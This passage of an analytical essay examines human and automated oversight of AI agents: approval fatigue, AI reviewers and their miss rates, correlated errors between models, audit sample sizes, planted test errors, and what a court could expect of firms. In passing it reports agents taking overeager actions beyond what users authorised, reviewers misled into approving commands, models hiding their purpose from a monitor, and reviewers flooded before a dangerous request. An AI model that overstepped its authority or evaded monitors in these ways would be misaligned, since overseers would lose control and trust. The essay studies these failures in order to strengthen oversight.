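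A misdirected payment is far less serious than a catastrophe, but protection against either can depend on an agent being too limited to cause it. If a firm's first agent never caused a large loss because it couldn't handle large bills, its clean record is weak evidence of how a better agent would behave with access to them. Upgrading the agent removes that protection, so the firm needs a new safeguard before it raises the limit on what the agent can pay.

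## How well approvals, automated reviewers and audits work in practice

The approval prompt is the safeguard most users meet first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts. After approving many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue.

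The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would accept most of them too. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and two users each reject 70, which gives both an acceptance rate of 93%. A careful user's rejections could include all five dangerous requests, while a user who rejected requests at random would most likely stop none of them.

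### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

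Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures could have other causes. Claude Code asks for approval unless the user changes a setting, so some of the rise may come from people who always disliked the prompts and eventually found the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which need more interruptions. Everyone in the sample had signed up within roughly the previous five months, so those who had reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users.

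More interruptions don't necessarily mean more errors caught. In Anthropic's data, only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If an agent makes ten mistakes and its user stops it after two of them, the data would include the two interruptions but not the other eight mistakes. To find those, someone would have to review a sample of the finished work.

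For agents built by other companies, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. A person who approved only those would get about eight prompts per 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly.

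Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. It sells agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but approval fatigue is a good reason to agree.

### What people check, and what they miss

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They preferred to break a job into small pieces, agree on a plan with the agent, and look at the result.

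Some developers reviewed the agent's code very thoroughly. One read and approved every line because colleagues would expect an exact account of how the code worked. Others skimmed, or relied most on the agent in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Corrections also created more work, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others, and the developer then had to review everything again.

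The biology laboratory that Passi and Singh visited doesn't watch its agents continuously either, but it checks their work far more carefully afterwards. The team sets an agent a fixed task, runs it, and goes through the output and the logs, which is how it discovered that one fly had stood in for the whole group. Passi and Singh warn against using an agent's own explanation in place of such records, because the explanation can be incomplete or wrong. But testing agents is this team's research project, and few offices could spend that long on an ordinary piece of work.

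In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic tests, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

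Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so Claude Code's heaviest users may not be its best overseers. People spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with about six where they missed it, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Their keystroke rate didn't differ detectably between the two, so an employer couldn't use it to measure diligence.

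A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task where the tests had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a web browser, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did much less to help people stop a problematic action once it was visible.

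When an agent fails, people tend to reword its instructions. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), changes to instructions made up 36% of the longer-term remedies that participants proposed. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to think of restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one preferred new instructions or more manual checking. That is unfortunate, because restrictions such as withholding a password still work when an agent misreads or ignores its instructions.

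### Software that approves the agent's actions

Developers have responded to approval fatigue by having a second AI model answer the approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes one such reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, and has to ask before it does anything outside. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user had three requests to consider instead of 720.

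Anthropic built a similar reviewer for Claude Code. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasons for them, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask a person. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, turns its reviewer on by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of conversations that use it are interrupted at least once.

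The three companies published different kinds of error rates, so the table is only a rough comparison. An "overeager" action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up.

| Reviewer | Actions it blocked | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of real overeager actions, 5.7% of invented data leaks |
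| OpenAI | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of invented overeager actions |
| Cursor | About 4% of all the actions it checked | Not published |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is the most informative of these figures because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted. But it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

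Reducing interruptions also meant missing more overeager actions. A quick first check missed 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added a slower second check, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A firm whose agent can do serious damage might reasonably prefer to use only the stricter first check and accept the delays.

Whether 17% is good depends on what the automated reviewer replaces. The reviewer is much better than no checks, which is what many users choose once they tire of prompts. Anthropic concedes that it may be worse than a person who reads every request carefully. None of the three companies has published how many dangerous requests its tired users approve, so nobody can say whether the reviewer is better or worse than the people it usually replaces.

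Adding another AI reviewer helps less than expected because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of models from a set of 15 that anyone can download and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both will miss the same action about 3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, that rises to more than 6%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but didn't eliminate shared errors. The developer who felt reassured when two agents agreed had some reason to be, but less than if two unrelated experts had agreed.

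OpenAI's researchers also found ways to mislead their reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it wouldn't detect harmful work inside. It also wouldn't detect a harmless-looking request from a model hiding its purpose. More generally, the UK's AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What an audit can prove

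Auditing a sample of finished work interrupts nobody, but finding no errors means little unless the sample is large. If an agent gets a share *p* of its payments wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen payments contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so an auditor who finds no errors in that many payments can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below *p*.

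| Claim about the agent | Error-free payments needed | Time needed at 50 checks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one error in 50 | About 150 | Three months |
| Fewer than one error in 5,000 | About 15,000 | 25 years |

If the auditor finds one error, the samples have to grow to about 240 and 24,000 payments. An auditor who notices only half of the errors needs twice as many clean payments to support the same claim.

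The agent also has to stay the same throughout. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the wholesale firm makes only 3,000 payments with each version. Even if the firm checked them all perfectly and treated them as a sample of what that version would do, it could claim an error rate no lower than one in 1,000, so it could never establish from its own records that the agent's rate was as low as one in 5,000.

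Small audits are much better at showing that an agent is unreliable than at confirming that it is reliable. The wholesale firm could spend $150 checking payments after each update and have about a 95% chance of noticing a return to one error in 50 payments.

A firm learns even less from an ordinary sample about the person or program that checks the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a sample of 100 items with only two defects. A reviewer who catches both scores 100%, and one who misses a single defect scores 50%. To find out how good its reviewer is, a firm needs more errors than its agent makes.

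### Planted errors

Airports have the same problem, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners practice and feedback and also lets the airport measure each screener's detection rate.

If the wholesale firm plants one false invoice among every 20 that its clerk reviews, the clerk will see 20 false invoices in 400 reviews. An agent that errs once in 5,000 payments would take more than eight years to make 20 real errors. But if the clerk catches 18 of the 20 planted invoices, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. That range is narrow enough to tell a fairly good reviewer from a poor one, but too wide to rank two good ones.

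The result also depends on which errors the firm plants. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment was in effect a test with planted errors, and participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task but only 8% in another. A firm could make its clerk look excellent by planting invoices with obvious mistakes, but it would learn more by planting copies of frauds that had fooled other companies.

Feedback may help people improve. In the same experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects across their first three solutions. After seeing how those solutions had done, they fixed 51% across the next three, though practice could explain some of the gain. They were just as confident in both rounds.

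Planted images test only the screener at the X-ray machine. To test a whole checkpoint, someone has to try to carry a banned item through it. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover American investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The wholesale firm could similarly ask an outsider to try to get a fictitious supplier paid. That would test the agent, the payment limits and the bank's checks as well as the clerk, and the firm might find that the weak point is not the clerk.

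### When there is too much to review

Even good reviewers have limited time. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the number of code changes per developer at the company rose 51% in a year, and the amount of code in each change roughly doubled. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

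Meta responded by having software approve the safest changes so people could concentrate on the rest. A routine that uses an agent to write code qualifies only if its changes caused no serious incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom rejected or reversed them. Each routine also has a daily limit on how many of its changes can go through. A separate model estimates the risk of each change, and an AI reviewer must find nothing risky, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten.

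By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. Changes it reviewed caused serious incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. But Meta had chosen these changes because they were safe, so they would probably have caused few incidents whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would randomly assign some eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two groups. Meta's figures do support the claim that a company can identify a large body of work that rarely goes wrong and stop having people review it.

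Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing at a steady percentage. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates that if the amount to review rises by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers absorbs about 2.6 years of growth. His model is theoretical, and he applies it to institutions that must accept whatever people send them, such as patent offices. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Naito also cites research showing that patent examiners who get less time for each application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

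Unlike a patent office, a firm can limit how many requests its reviewers receive, because it decides how much work to give its agents. If a clerk can properly review 30 payments a day and the agents send 60, the firm can hold the other 30 until the next day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who get tired, and concludes that too many requests can make a system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the clerk with harmless requests before sending a dangerous one.

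### What a court could reasonably expect

A court can judge whether a precaution was reasonable without a randomised trial, by asking whether it was available and affordable and whether there was good reason to think it would work. On those grounds, it could already expect firms to enforce limits on what an agent can reach. A sandbox or a bank's payment cap doesn't depend on a person staying alert, and Codex has its sandbox on by default. A firm that gave an agent full access because the approval prompts were annoying would have a weak defence.

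A court could also expect a person to approve the few actions that nobody can undo. It shouldn't expect approval of everything, or give a firm much credit for it, because a firm can have a log of 10,000 accepted prompts even if nobody read them.

The case for automated reviewers is strong for coding agents and weak elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all offer one, so a firm that turned off approval prompts without turning on the reviewer should have to explain why. But relying on the reviewer alone would be careless where a mistake could do great damage. Anthropic warns that its reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. For agents that pay invoices or handle medical records, these companies' figures give little indication of how much a reviewer would miss, and it would be too early for a court to require one.

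Checking 150 payments after each update takes so little work that almost any business whose agent handles money can be expected to do it. If the firm finds no errors, a court shouldn't accept that as proof that errors are as rare as one in 5,000. Showing that would take about 15,000 checks, which are the developer's or a regulator's job, so a court shouldn't blame a small firm for not doing them.

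Planting errors to test reviewers is the hardest method to judge. Airports have done it for years, but there is still little evidence on how well it works for people who oversee agents. A bank with 50 people reviewing agents' payments could easily run such tests, and would struggle to justify relying on untested reviewers. A wholesaler with one clerk could fairly say it had never heard of the method, though that excuse will weaken as the method spreads. Someone whose Dot orders the groceries can't reasonably be expected to plant false orders.
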